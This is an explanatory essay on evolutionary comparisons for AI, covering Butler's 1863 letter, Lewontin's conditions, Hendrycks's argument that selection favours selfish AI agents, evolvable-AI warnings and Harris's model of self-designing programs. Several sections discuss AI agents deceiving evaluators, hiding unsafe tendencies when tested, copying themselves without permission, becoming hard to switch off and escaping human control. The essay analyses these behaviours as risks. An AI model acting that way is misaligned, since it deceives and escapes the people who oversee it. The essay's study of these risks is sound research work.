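# Evolutionary comparisons for humans and AI: symbiosis, food chains, selective breeding and the tree of life

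## The evolutionary ideas that the comparisons borrow

Evolutionary comparisons liken humans, artificial intelligence (AI) or both to living things to work out how people will live alongside capable machines. Writers have called AI a rival species, a domesticated animal, a symbiotic partner, a new top predator and a new branch of the tree of life. Different comparisons lead to different forecasts, because a rival displaces its competitors, while a symbiotic partner loses something if the other dies. All the comparisons borrow terms from evolutionary biology and ecology, where they have fairly exact meanings that are often lost when writers apply them to AI.

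### Butler's letter of 1863

The comparisons are nearly as old as the theory behind them. In 1860, a year after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, his American colleague Asa Gray reviewed the book and asked readers to imagine boats that could breed, so that a new rig or rudder would pass to a boat's descendants. According to the history *Babbage Meets Darwin*, this may be the first published analogy between biological evolution and the development of technology. Samuel Butler, then a young sheep farmer in New Zealand, took the idea much further in *Darwin Among the Machines*, which the Christchurch newspaper The Press printed in June 1863 as a letter signed "Cellarius". The letter contains most of the comparisons that later writers made.

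Butler begins by classifying machines as a new kingdom beside the vegetable and the animal, descended from simple types such as the lever. He wants someone better informed than he is to sort them into genera and species and look for rudimentary organs, useless parts that show descent from an older machine. He says the watch descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day replace clocks entirely, leaving them as extinct as the early reptiles. He attributes such changes to "subservience to the use of man", which he says has done among machines what natural selection does among plants and animals.

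Butler then says that people are building their own successors and will in time be to the machines what horses and dogs now are to people. He expects this to go fairly well. He says the machines will have no jealousy, avarice or ambition, and will treat people kindly because they need people to feed them, repair them and deliver their young. He argues that if every other animal in Great Britain died and foreign trade stopped, a great many humans would die too, and that machines would fare at least as badly without humans. He supposes that people will be better off domesticated than in their "present wild state". Then he abruptly calls for war to the death against every machine. He answers anyone who objects that such a war is impossible by saying this only proves that the servitude has begun.

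Butler's argument is inconsistent about who will control the machines' reproduction. He says it will always remain in human hands, but a few sentences later he allows that machines may eventually develop reproductive organs of their own, since people are so keen to give them some. This matters because a horse is a domestic animal by virtue of somebody else deciding which horses breed. Even if many engineers spend their days tending boilers, people are the breeders and the machines are the livestock as long as people decide which machines get built again.

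### What natural selection requires

Butler leaned on natural selection without defining it. A modern definition runs: change in a population because some heritable variants leave more copies than others, with nobody choosing. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, broke the process into three conditions, in a summary that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited:

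1. Variation: individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
2. Differential fitness: different variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Heredity: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

The list includes neither genes nor scarcity. Lewontin says a population would still evolve if offspring resembled their parents because of culture. And if two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use but one divides faster, selection is still happening. Selection can also act on molecules. Lewontin reports experiments in which Spiegelman and his colleagues let an enzyme copy RNA in a simple mixture. Copying errors produced variants, and when the mixture contained a chemical that hinders copying, one variant doubled every 2.0 minutes while the original took 4.1. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute,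 so the variant had an advantage only when the chemical was present.

The arithmetic of a spreading variant is short. The textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, also by Godfrey-Smith, gives the simplest model. A population holds two types, A and B, which copy themselves exactly and then die. Write $p$ for A's share of the population, and $W_A$ and $W_B$ for the average number of offspring that each type leaves. A's share in the next generation is

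$$p' = \frac{pW_A}{pW_A + (1-p)W_B}$$

Suppose A starts at 1 percent of the population, and each A leaves 11 offspring while each B leaves 10. A's share is about 1.1 percent after one generation, still under 3 percent after ten, 54 percent after fifty and above 99 percent after a hundred. B becomes rare even though its numbers multiply tenfold in every generation, because A's multiply elevenfold.

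Biologists call the quantity $W$ fitness, meaning the expected number of offspring or copies. An organism that is equally likely to leave no offspring or ten has a fitness of five. The word misleads people, because fitness in this sense does not measure merit, health or happiness.

Lewontin later described his conditions as sufficient for evolution, and that is slightly too strong. Take four individuals, two large (size 2) and two small (size 1). One large individual leaves a large and a small offspring, the other large one leaves a large one, one small individual leaves a small one, and the last leaves none. Large individuals did better, offspring mostly resemble their parents, and yet the new generation again has two large and two small. An equation due to George Price shows where the change went:

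$$\Delta \bar{Z} = \mathrm{Cov}(Z, W) + E_W(\Delta Z)$$

Here $\bar{Z}$ is average size and $W$ is each individual's number of offspring divided by the population's average. The first term measures how far larger individuals out-reproduce smaller ones, and is +0.25 here. The second measures how far offspring differ from their own parents, weighted by how many offspring each parent has, and is −0.25. This second term includes any change between parent and offspring, so it could easily be the larger one for machines whose makers rework them between generations.

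### Who chooses, and where descent leads

In artificial selection, or selective breeding, people decide which individuals reproduce, according to traits they want. Lewontin's conditions and the formula for $p'$ still apply, but the numbers that go into the formula now come from people's choices. A docile bull leaves many calves because a farmer likes docile bulls, and would lose that advantage without the farmer. Domestication is shaping a population this way over generations. A feral population descends from a domesticated one but reproduces without human control.

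Darwin used breeding to introduce natural selection, which may be why his early readers blurred the two. Gray imagined people choosing the best boats for each purpose, and wrote "this is natural selection". Butler gave human use the role that natural selection has in the wild. Both were describing what we would now call artificial selection. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, consider this human direction the most important difference between the evolution of AI and paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution. Engineers partly understand what they are building and can partly predict the effect of a change, so they make large leaps, whereas organisms mostly evolve in small steps. Boudry and Friederich also stress that Lewontin's conditions are minimal. A population can meet all of them and still be a marginal case of Darwinian evolution, so we should be cautious about applying conclusions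 from lions or wolves to it.

Over long periods, species split and their descendants split again, forming a branching tree that links all species on earth. Living species are the tips of the branches, and all are equally recent. Boudry and Friederich put the split between humans and gorillas at about ten million years ago. Gorillas have been evolving for just as long since then as humans have, so they are our cousins rather than an earlier stage of human evolution. Selection works through local, short-term advantage and has no destination, so the tree has no top. Boudry and Friederich complain that many early predictions about machines relied on the opposite idea, that evolution drives life towards perfection and machines must be the next stage. Butler's question about who will succeed man "in the supremacy of the earth" seems to reflect that idea. A new branch may be very dangerous to neighbouring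 ones, but the reason for thinking so has to come from the traits of whatever is on it.

The tree's branches also stay separate only if traits pass from parent to offspring, which biologists call vertical transmission. Bacteria often pass genes to others that are not their offspring, and this horizontal transmission links separate branches. Companies similarly link the ancestries of their products when they copy one another.

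### Signs of effect

Ecologists describe how two kinds of organism interact by recording whether each one gains (+), loses (−) or is unaffected (0). We can infer little about these effects from the organisms' ancestry.

| Relation | Effect on the two sides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predation | + / − | lynx and hare |
| Parasitism | + / − | tapeworm and host |
| Competition | − / − | two plants drawing on the same soil water |
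| Mutualism | + / + | bee and flower |
| Commensalism | + / 0 | barnacle and whale |

Symbiosis means any close and lasting association between different kinds of organism, so it covers parasitism as well as mutualism and commensalism. People who speak warmly of a "symbiosis" with AI usually mean mutualism, in which both sides benefit. In both predation and parasitism, one organism benefits and the other is harmed, but a predator kills its prey and moves on to the next, whereas a parasite lives on or in its host and often loses its home if the host dies.

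The signs stand for survival and reproduction, which don't always match welfare. Boudry and Friederich note that humans and their livestock make up more than 96 percent of mammal mass. By that measure cattle have benefited greatly from people, and even a cow in a feedlot gets a plus. Anyone who hopes that AI will be a mutualist should ask whether the plus for humans means more than continued existence.

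Butler himself moved between the table's categories. In 1863 he wrote that the interests of people and machines were inseparable, which is mutualism. Two years later, in an essay called *Lucubratio Ebria*, he described machines as extra human limbs, which left no second party. By 1872, in the machine chapters of his novel *Erewhon*, he had machines preying on human materialism like parasites, and he feared that human bodies would degenerate as machines did more of the work. *Babbage Meets Darwin* traces all three versions. Machinery had not changed that much in nine years, so the category depended largely on which effects Butler chose to count.

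### How an AI model is made and copied

The machines in today's comparisons are mostly large language models and the systems that companies build on them. Such a model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. The weights start out more or less random. Developers have the model guess each next word (strictly, each next fragment of a word) in enormous amounts of human writing. They measure the error, calculate whether raising or lowering each weight would have reduced it, and shift every weight slightly in that direction. Repeating this step a vast number of times is called gradient descent, and it produces a model that can continue almost any text. In further training, people or other models standing in for them score the answers, or a program checks whether a task was done correctly, and developers adjust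 the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. One purpose of this stage is to improve alignment, the degree to which an AI system does what the people it serves intend and what is good for them.

The finished weights are a file that anyone who has it can copy exactly. A company may keep the file and sell access to copies running on its own servers, or publish it for others to run and alter. Many copies can work at once. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) mentions OpenAI's report of roughly 10,000 AI agents running concurrently on one mathematical problem. To make the next model, developers may train a new network from scratch, continue training the old weights, merge the weights of several models, or train one model to imitate another's outputs (distillation). A series of models linked by copying, further training, merging or imitation is an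 AI lineage. Lo and Zhao describe such lineages as replicating through deployment and distillation, varying through training, and competing for computing resources, capital and attention. This roughly fits Lewontin's list, but there are differences. For example, running copies of one file all have the same weights, and gradient descent changes a single model rather than selecting among many.

### What an argument by analogy has to show

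Nine years after his letter in The Press, Butler wrote to Darwin, on 11 May 1872, to explain the machine chapters of *Erewhon*. He called their theory "obviously absurd" and said he had first developed it "for mere fun", then put it in the novel to show how easily a little ingenuity can make an absurd proposition plausible. His target was an eighteenth-century work of theology, Joseph Butler's *The Analogy of Religion*. The letter is partly an apology to a man he feared he had offended, and he had kept returning to the idea for years, so he may have taken it more seriously than he admits there, though his warning about analogies holds even if he did.

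Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the form of an argument by analogy. A source and a target are alike in some known respects, and the source has a further feature, so the target is inferred to have that feature or a similar one. The conclusion never follows with certainty, and counting resemblances does little to support it. In 1785, Thomas Reid thought it reasonable to suppose that other planets had inhabitants because, like the earth, they orbit the sun, take their light from it and turn on an axis. Bartha takes another example from Peter Achinstein. Among swans, "has the same colour as" follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with" does among line segments. Swans of one colour tend to gather in groups, but this gives no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so.

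The similarities in an analogy have to be relevant to the feature it is used to infer. Mary Hesse, whose 1966 account Bartha discusses, required a causal connection between the known similarities and that feature in the source, the case the analogy draws on. She also required that no essential part of the source's causal story be known to be missing from the target, the case the analogy is applied to. Bartha thinks the causal requirement is too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning because lightning shared a dozen properties with electricity in the laboratory, and he had no causal account. But Franklin proposed to test his prediction, and his next sentence was "Let the experiment be made." Nobody can run the equivalent experiment on a century of life among machines, which is a good reason to hold the comparisons with AI to something like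 Hesse's standard. That means finding what produces the result in the biological case and checking whether it is present in the AI case.

Butler's argument for kind machines does poorly on this test. He argues that humans depend on their animals and treat them kindly, so machines that depend on humans will be kind as well. Yet people depend on sheep and also eat them, as Butler himself says. Dependence explains why a farmer keeps a flock going, but treating each sheep well seems to need a further cause, perhaps that neglected animals yield less or that the farmer cares about them. Butler replies that machines cannot eat us, but ruling out one kind of harm doesn't give them a motive for kindness. At most, the comparison gives machines a reason to keep some humans alive for as long as the machines need them.

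The test matters more for some uses of a comparison than for others. Gray called his breeding boats a "homely illustration". He wanted to help readers picture how variation and selection work, and the boats can do that even though real boats never breed. Butler was predicting, or pretending to, and a prediction depends on the cause being present. Even then, a writer can claim very little for the comparison. Darwin told a correspondent in 1860 that the analogy with domestic breeding made natural selection probable only "in some very slight degree", and that the real test of the hypothesis was whether it explained a large number of facts.

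Lo and Zhao open their paper with Butler's sentence about dependence, but then use a mathematical model instead of relying on the likeness to livestock. They assume, among other things, that helping humans reduces an AI system's own replication, and that humans help to restore AI systems after failures that hit many copies at once. They then calculate when selection favours the helpful systems. A reader who doubts an assumption can change it and see how the result changes, which a comparison with horses and dogs doesn't allow. The mathematics can't establish that real developers and AI lineages behave as the model assumes, so that has to be checked by observation.

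## AI as a rival favoured by natural selection

Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because they would need people. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes the best-known modern argument from evolution, and his conclusion is much darker. He thinks that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) will compete to be used and copied, and that those that spread furthest will do so in ways that harm humans. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) compares the likely outcome to an invasive species displacing the natives, in this case humans. Agents could displace humans without hating anyone or even wanting power, as long as they are the kind that leaves more copies.

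### From competition to selfish agents

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential agents will probably be selfish.

He goes through Lewontin's conditions to show that selection will operate on AI. He expects variation because an army, a company and someone who wants a personal assistant need different things, so there will be many kinds of agent rather than a single one that takes over overnight. Heredity, which he calls retention, holds as long as each new system resembles earlier ones. Developers adapt old models and imitate their rivals, and even when they train a network from scratch they reuse earlier designs and data. Agents will also differ in success, because people will keep and copy some and drop others. Being useful helps an agent spread, as does merely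 seeming useful. Being hard to switch off also helps, since an owner is more likely to shut down an agent that nothing else depends on.

The selection comes from competition. Suppose one company tells its agent not to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The rival's agent can do everything the law-abiding one can, plus some profitable illegal things, so Hendrycks expects it to do better overall. He expects the same pressure to weaken supervision, because managers who check an agent's work for months without finding a mistake will stop checking, and firms that keep checking will be slower than firms that don't. Armed forces face harsher pressure. Commanders may accept a 10 percent chance of losing control of autonomous weapons if they expect certain defeat without them.

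Hendrycks argues from history that competition has already made AI lose some of its safer properties. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. Developers then moved to neural networks, which learn their own methods and perform far better but are much harder to understand. This is decent evidence that people will give up transparency for performance. But his argument also depends on people putting up with agents that work against them, and this history doesn't show that they will. Another of his examples is a highly competitive industry that became safer. He reports that deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95 percent in twenty years. He credits regulation, so he would presumably agree that the effects of competition depend on the rules.

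The claim that selection favours selfishness starts with animals. Male lions often kill cubs that other males have fathered, because a lioness without cubs is ready to mate sooner. A gene that made males spare all cubs would soon become rare, since its bearers would father fewer cubs. The lion needs no malice to behave this way, and Hendrycks likewise calls an AI system selfish if its behaviour spreads it at the expense of humans, whatever it intends. By this standard, a system that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often selfish, even if it has no concept of a human.

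This is a very broad use of "selfish", and Hendrycks sometimes makes it broader still by describing selfish behaviour as behaviour that increases propagation, "often" at the expense of others. If increasing its own propagation is enough to make a system selfish, then selection favours selfish systems by definition, but a spelling checker that spreads because people like it is selfish too. The alarming conclusion requires that the spread of these systems harms humans, which Lewontin's conditions don't imply. A trait can also spread by helping the people who do the copying. Hendrycks writes that because natural selection is assured under basic conditions, the only remaining question is how intense it will be. I don't think that follows, because the direction of selection is also open, and intense selection for trustworthy agents would be good.

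Intensity does matter, though, and Hendrycks has a good point about generation time. How far a population evolves depends on how many generations pass, and he imagines AI systems modifying and copying themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour. In the simple two-type model of selection, a variant that leaves 1 percent more copies than its competitor in each generation needs about 920 generations to go from 1 percent of the population to 99 percent. That takes about 23,000 years at the human pace of 25 years per generation, and under six weeks at one generation per hour. But if a generation means a new commercial model every six months, it takes about 460 years, which leaves people plenty of time to notice and intervene. So selection would be as fast as Hendrycks fears only if agents produced their successors without waiting for people.

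### Why animal cooperation may not protect humans

Evolution has also produced a good deal of cooperation. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for group members that failed to feed, and sterile worker ants raise young that aren't their own. Hendrycks reviews the mechanisms biologists use to explain such cases and argues that none would lead AI agents to look after humans.

One is kin selection, in which helping relatives spreads genes that the helper shares with them. A gene for helping can spread when

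$$rb > c$$

where $c$ is the cost to the helper, $b$ is the benefit to the recipient and $r$ is how closely the two are related. (Hendrycks states the inequality backwards, but his conclusion doesn't depend on it.) Since $r$ between humans and AI systems is roughly zero, no benefit to humans is large enough. Hendrycks remarks that we are far more closely related to cows than to AI, and that we wouldn't like AI to treat us as we treat cows. AI systems could be closely related to one another, so kin selection might well make them favour their own kind.

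Reciprocity works between strangers only while each has something to offer. In the standard model, natural selection favours helping a partner who will return the favour if the chance of meeting again is greater than $c/b$, where $c$ is what the helper gives up and $b$ is what the returned favour is worth. If $c$ is 1 and $b$ is 5, the chance must be above 20 percent. If $b$ falls to 1, the helper gains nothing even if they are certain to meet again. Hendrycks expects the value of human favours to fall as AI outperforms people at more tasks. He makes a similar point about group selection, in which groups of cooperators outcompete other groups. A mixed group of humans and AI agents would beat an all-AI group only if the humans added something. Competition between groups can also make members vicious to outsiders, as it does among chimpanzees.

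The remaining hope is that more intelligent agents will reason their way to better morals. Hendrycks says this needs three things to be true: reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans when AI applies them, and agents that know them will act on them. If each had an independent 80 percent chance of being true, the chance of all three would be only about 51 percent. True morality might not be good for humans. For example, a powerful agent that wanted to maximise total pleasure might decide that humans use too much space and energy, and replace them with digital minds that get more pleasure from the same resources.

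I find most of this convincing as an account of what would happen if nobody controlled the copying. The argument is weaker while people do control it, because they can also spread helpful traits by selecting for them, as breeders do with docility in cattle. Maarten Boudry, co-author of *The Selfish Machine*, uses domestication to make this reply in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026).

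Hendrycks anticipates this reply, arguing that people who are nominally in control often have to choose whatever keeps them competitive, so he counts nearly all industrial AI development as natural selection. This stretches the term. A farmer who breeds cows for milk because dairies pay for it is also responding to competition, and we still call that artificial selection. But his point doesn't depend on the label. A developer who breeds a safer, less profitable agent may lose customers to one who doesn't, and the safer agent would then leave few copies even though somebody chose it.

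### The counter-measures Hendrycks proposes

His remedies are meant to change which agents succeed, or to restrain the ones that do. He begins with the objectives that developers reward in training, which can easily go wrong. In one boat-racing game, an AI system learned to circle through the same three targets, collecting points and catching fire, and never finished the race. He suggests a simulated "moral parliament" to avoid committing an agent to a single flawed goal. Delegates for different moral theories would bargain over what the agent should do. If people think utilitarianism has a 40 percent chance of being right, it gets 40 percent of the delegates.

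Rewards alone can't remove every bad trait, because an agent may behave well only while somebody is testing it. Volkswagen's software similarly cut its cars' emissions only during official tests. Hendrycks therefore wants developers to look inside models for signs of deception and to add an artificial conscience, a separate module that blocks unacceptable actions.

He also wants institutions that deal with many agents at once. One is an AI "Leviathan", a coalition of AI agents, with human help, that unites against any member trying to seize power. It would fail if one agent became stronger than all the others combined, and it would be a disaster if the coalition turned on humans. Hendrycks knows that each of these measures has weaknesses, and argues for combining them so that some work where others fail.

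He ends with three recommendations: support safety research, avoid giving AI systems rights (or the capacity to suffer) for the next several decades, and have companies and countries cooperate to "extinguish competitive pressures". Withholding rights would keep people free to delete unsafe systems. Cooperation is the most central to his argument, since little would push developers towards selfish agents without competition, but it is also much the hardest of the three to carry out.

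### Breeders, ecosystems and evolvable AI

Three years later, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, gave a related warning in *Evolvable AI*, published in the journal PNAS in April 2026. They define evolvable AI as systems "whose components, learning rules, and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution". They think it may soon emerge from current trends, and they distinguish two ways it could evolve.

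In a breeder scenario, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction. Researchers already do this on a small scale, using repeated variation and selection to improve prompts, the written instructions that steer a model, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment that nobody controls. For example, agents might rent their own servers and pay for them with money they earn online. The agents that earned the most would run the most copies of themselves, whether or not anyone approved of how they earned it. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but say regulators will struggle to apply it until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds.

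The distinction separates two worries that Hendrycks tends to treat as one, since he sees little difference between selection by people under pressure and selection that nobody directs. Müller and his colleagues worry about both. A press release from their institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, contrasts AI with livestock (*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*). Thousands of years of breeding have made farm animals easier to control, because traits such as milk yield don't help a cow outwit a farmer. AI developers breed for cognitive ability, which may well help a system deceive people and escape. A commentary on the blog The NESS (2026) points out that nobody has yet bred an animal more intelligent than its breeders. Müller and his colleagues don't think escape requires great intelligence, however, since the rabies virus manipulates mammals without having any.

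They also expect AI to evolve faster than organisms, partly because AI systems can inherit acquired traits. A blacksmith's children aren't born with the blacksmith's muscles, but if a model learns a skill in training, every copy of its weights has the skill from the start. Designers, whether people or machines, can also improve systems deliberately instead of waiting for random mutations. Both effects count as change between parent and offspring in the Price equation, so AI could evolve quickly even when selection is weak. Both effects also give designers more control over the direction of evolution than any animal breeder has had.

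### How imperfect control selects for escape

The most distinctive claim in the press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research is that imperfect control over reproduction favours, above all, traits that help evade that control. Bacteria that survive an antibiotic are disproportionately resistant, and their descendants fill the space the others leave. Pests evolve resistance to pesticides in the same way.

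This can happen quickly, as in this invented example. Suppose a population has a million ordinary individuals and 80 resistant ones, and each round of culling removes 99 percent of the ordinary individuals but only 50 percent of the resistant ones.

| | Ordinary | Resistant | Resistant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000,000 | 80 | 0.008% |
| After round 1 | 10,000 | 40 | 0.4% |
| After round 2 | 100 | 20 | 17% |
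| After round 3 | 1 | 10 | 91% |

Only 11 individuals remain out of more than a million, but the ratio of resistant to ordinary variants has risen fiftyfold in every round. If the survivors multiply back to a million, about 91 percent of them will be resistant, and the next cull will remove only about 54 percent of the population instead of 99. Resistance often brings a disadvantage, but a modest one doesn't change the result much. If resistant individuals grow back only half as fast as ordinary ones between rounds, they still make up 71 percent after the third.

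For AI, the cull might be a safety test that catches 99 percent of the agents that would copy themselves without permission, but only half of those that hide the tendency when watched. The arithmetic applies if the hiding is heritable, developers build the next generation from whatever passes, and the population grows back. Without regrowth, a few more rounds of testing would eliminate even the agents that hide the tendency. A developer who responds to a failed test by abandoning the whole lineage is therefore much better off than one who deletes only the agents it catches and continues with the rest.

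The biologists conclude that human control over AI reproduction has to be central, absolute and complete. That is a lot to ask, and a less absolute response may also help. Resistance spreads because one variant survives more often than the other, so a cull that removed 99 percent of both would leave their ratio unchanged. Adding a different kind of check can narrow the gap in survival. If 80 in a million can evade one check, 80 in a million can evade another, and the two abilities are independent, only about six in a billion can evade both. Hendrycks's stack of imperfect safeguards rests on the same reasoning. That reasoning fails if one general talent for deception defeats every check, which is presumably more likely for an intelligent agent than for a bacterium.

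In their later *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add that breeders can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. They also cite experiments in which models copied themselves. They think AI and humans share resources that an efficient replicator would eventually divert, so even one indifferent to humans would be dangerous.

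### Cowen asks for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen objected to Hendrycks's paper soon after it appeared, in a post on his blog Marginal Revolution titled *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* Cowen says Hendrycks puts the probability of doom above 80 percent, a figure that isn't in the paper, and he can't see how a string of verbal arguments supports so much confidence. Evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models, so he asks why Hendrycks hasn't built one.

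Cowen wants it to include people's tendency to reproduce and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least in the early days. People were already choosing GPT-4 over GPT-3.5, and he doubts that most of them want a ruthless assistant any more than a ruthless employee. He also wants it to include contracts. In economics, a principal is someone who hires an agent to do a job. The principal often can't see how hard the agent works, so the contract ties pay to results. If the agent doesn't mind risk, the principal can let it bear the whole gain or loss from its decisions, which gives it every reason to make good ones. A risk-averse agent wants some guaranteed pay, which weakens its incentive, so it shirks a little. If AI agents shirked altogether, people might stop investing in them.

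Cowen is right that Hendrycks never models these choices. Hendrycks does discuss usefulness as a route to success, but he gives at least as much attention to the appearance of usefulness. When people reward answers they believe are correct, they also reward false answers that match their mistakes. An agent can therefore please people without being useful to them, and Cowen's point about people's preferences doesn't distinguish between the two. The contracts only work on an agent that wants what the principal can offer and can't take it. Hendrycks expects both conditions to fail once agents are far more capable than people, and Cowen claims only that contracts will work "for some while".

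### Harris's theory of self-designing AI

A formal model that includes human choice came three years later, from the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, imagines programs that design their own successors while humans decide how much computing power each program's successors get. Let $y_m(t)$ be the amount of program $m$ running in generation $t$, $f_m$ its fitness, meaning the computing power that humans allot to its descendants, and $Q_{nm}$ the probability that it designs program $n$. Then

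$$y_n(t+1) = \sum_m Q_{nm} f_m y_m(t)$$

Humans control $f$ but not $Q$, because they don't choose what a program designs. The possible programs form an infinite branching tree, and a lineage never returns to an earlier point, whereas in biological models a mutation can later reverse.

Harris shows that fitness need not rise in such a system. If every program designs one successor, and each successor is a little worse than its parent, fitness can fall to zero because there is nothing better to select. A program's long-run success depends less on its own fitness than on its descendants' fitness. Suppose program A has fitness 3 but all its descendants have fitness 1, while program B and all its descendants have fitness 2. A's lineage is larger after one generation, by 3 to 2, but B's is larger after two, by 4 to 3, and after ten, by 1,024 to 3. Harris calls the long-run growth factor per generation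 the lineage exponent, which is 1 for A and 2 for B.

To guarantee improvement, Harris adds a condition called η-locking. Every program must have at least some fixed probability η of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only further copies of itself. Locking keeps the population from losing a good design once it has appeared. Harris proves that if the fitness programs can reach also has an upper limit, average fitness converges to that limit. Locked copies near the limit multiply faster than everything else, so their share of the population approaches 100 percent.

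His result on deception is the most relevant to Hendrycks's argument. Harris assumes that a program's fitness is the sum of a part from genuine capability and a part from deceiving its human evaluators, and that programs inherit the two independently. Given locking and a limit on fitness, selection then pushes both parts to their maximum. Suppose the most capable honest program has fitness 10, and the best deception adds 3. If locked copies of this program and an equally capable deceptive version start out equal in number, the honest ones make up less than 7 percent after ten generations and about half a percent after twenty.

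Harris suggests allotting computing power by automated, objective tests instead of human judgement. Programs might still learn to game the tests, but they would gain nothing by fooling people. He also warns that a good average may not be enough if a single bad program can cause a catastrophe, even when nearly all the others are close to the best possible.

This answers part of what Cowen asked for. People in Harris's model choose which programs reproduce, so programs evolve to please them, as Cowen predicted, and evolve to deceive them when deception is pleasing. But Harris assumes that deception increases fitness rather than deriving this. If evaluators caught and punished deception often enough, it would reduce fitness, and honesty would evolve under the same mathematics. The model includes neither contracts nor the decentralised market that Cowen wanted, in which many buyers make their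 own choices. Harris also leaves out communication between AI systems, coalitions, merging of code, and any response by AI systems to what people do. Since humans control fitness throughout, he is modelling a breeder scenario, and his results can't show whether people will lose control of reproduction, the outcome that Hendrycks and the biologists fear most.

### Deductions and bets about markets

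Some steps in these arguments are deductions, so anyone who accepts the premises cannot reasonably reject the conclusions. If variants are heritable and differ in reproductive success, the population will change, except in unusual cases where changes between parents and offspring cancel the effect. If a cull spares resistant variants more often than ordinary ones, the resistant variants' share of the population rises. If deceiving evaluators adds to fitness under Harris's assumptions, deception reaches its maximum.

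The argument that selfish agents will come to dominate the world depends on predictions, mostly about markets, that don't follow from Lewontin's conditions. Hendrycks predicts that firms with weaker supervision will outcompete careful ones, that customers will reward agents with looser constraints, and that governments and companies won't cooperate well enough to prevent this. The biologists predict that agents will at some point reproduce without anyone's permission. These predictions may be sound, but they need support of their own.

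Whether customers reward selfish agents probably depends on who gets hurt. If an agent cheats its own customer and the customer finds out, the customer has a reason to switch. Cowen's point about people choosing what pleases them is strongest in this case. But when an agent cheats other people, its customer may benefit, so ordinary competition would do little to remove such an agent and might well favour it. Removing it would take laws, liability or the customer's own scruples.

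## AI as a domesticated animal

Hendrycks and the biologists draw most of their warnings from lions, bacteria and pests, which nobody bred. Several other writers think AI has more in common with dogs. Dogs have sharp teeth and are fairly intelligent, but they descend mostly from animals that people kept because they didn't bite the family. If developers, customers and regulators keep the AI models that serve them well, the models may turn out docile for the same reason.

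### Intelligence without a survival instinct

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun (2019) make an older and simpler argument that doesn't involve breeding. They argue that the impulse to dominate others comes from the survival instinct, which is a product of evolution. AI never needed to evolve, so they expect it to have neither the impulse nor the instinct. People easily confuse intelligence with ambition because human intelligence evolved in creatures that were also competing to survive and reproduce. The article's central claim, as quoted in the newsletter Turing Post, is that intelligence doesn't supply a goal but is "merely the means to achieve it". The article adds that dominance-seeking in animals is associated more with testosterone than with intelligence.

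The distinction between ability and motive is sound, but the premise that AI doesn't evolve is disputable. Hendrycks makes a fair case that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. If he is right, Zador and LeCun's argument could become a reason to expect AI to seek dominance, since they hold that evolution produces that drive.

### Darwinian spaces

Boudry and Friederich try to keep the conclusion without that premise. The evolution of wolves and the breeding of poodles both meet Lewontin's conditions, so to tell such processes apart they use what Godfrey-Smith calls Darwinian spaces. Imagine a graph with an axis for each property that makes a process more or less like textbook natural selection. Every evolving population is a point on the graph. Paradigm cases lie in one region and marginal cases lie further out, with no sharp border between them. The axes include:

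- Fidelity of copying. In complex cells, DNA copying leaves at most about one mutation per ten billion base pairs, which preserves good designs but still produces some variants.
- Reproductive specialisation. In animals only egg and sperm cells found the next generation, whereas slime moulds have no such clear division.
- Smoothness of the fitness landscape. If small changes to an organism make small changes to its fitness, a lineage can improve step by step. On a rugged landscape a small change may be ruinous.
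- Dependence on intrinsic features. If lightning kills half a herd at random, the survivors had luck and not better traits.

AI is hard to place on some of these axes. Computers can copy a file perfectly, which produces no variation, so Boudry and Friederich ask whether new variants would come from copying errors or from designers' deliberate changes. Success also depends only partly on a model's own qualities. A mediocre model may spread because its maker already has a billion customers.

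AI development departs furthest from the paradigm of natural selection in its use of foresight. Natural selection can't favor a variant that does badly now for the sake of a later gain, because that variant leaves few descendants to benefit. An aircraft designer can accept a short-term loss because she can use aerodynamics to predict how a wing will behave before anyone builds it. Engineers use foresight to choose both which variants to try and which to keep, and Boudry and Friederich think the second choice matters more. Even if every mutation were random, breeders could still produce quiet dogs by keeping only the quiet ones.

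This is the core of Boudry and Friederich's case against Hendrycks. He says the difference between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance, and he is right as far as Lewontin's conditions go. But he expects AI agents to be ruthless because blind selection has produced ruthless animals. Boudry and Friederich argue that he shows AI fits a broad definition of natural selection, then draws a conclusion that holds only for a narrow one.

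### Competing breeders and gentle dogs

Dog breeders may compete hard for buyers, and those whose dogs nobody wants go out of business, but this competition doesn't make the dogs aggressive. A dog has descendants if it suits a breeder, and in many breeds that means being meek and obedient. Owners often kill a dog that attacks people, or at least keep it from breeding. So the population meets Lewontin's conditions, and aggression lowers fitness.

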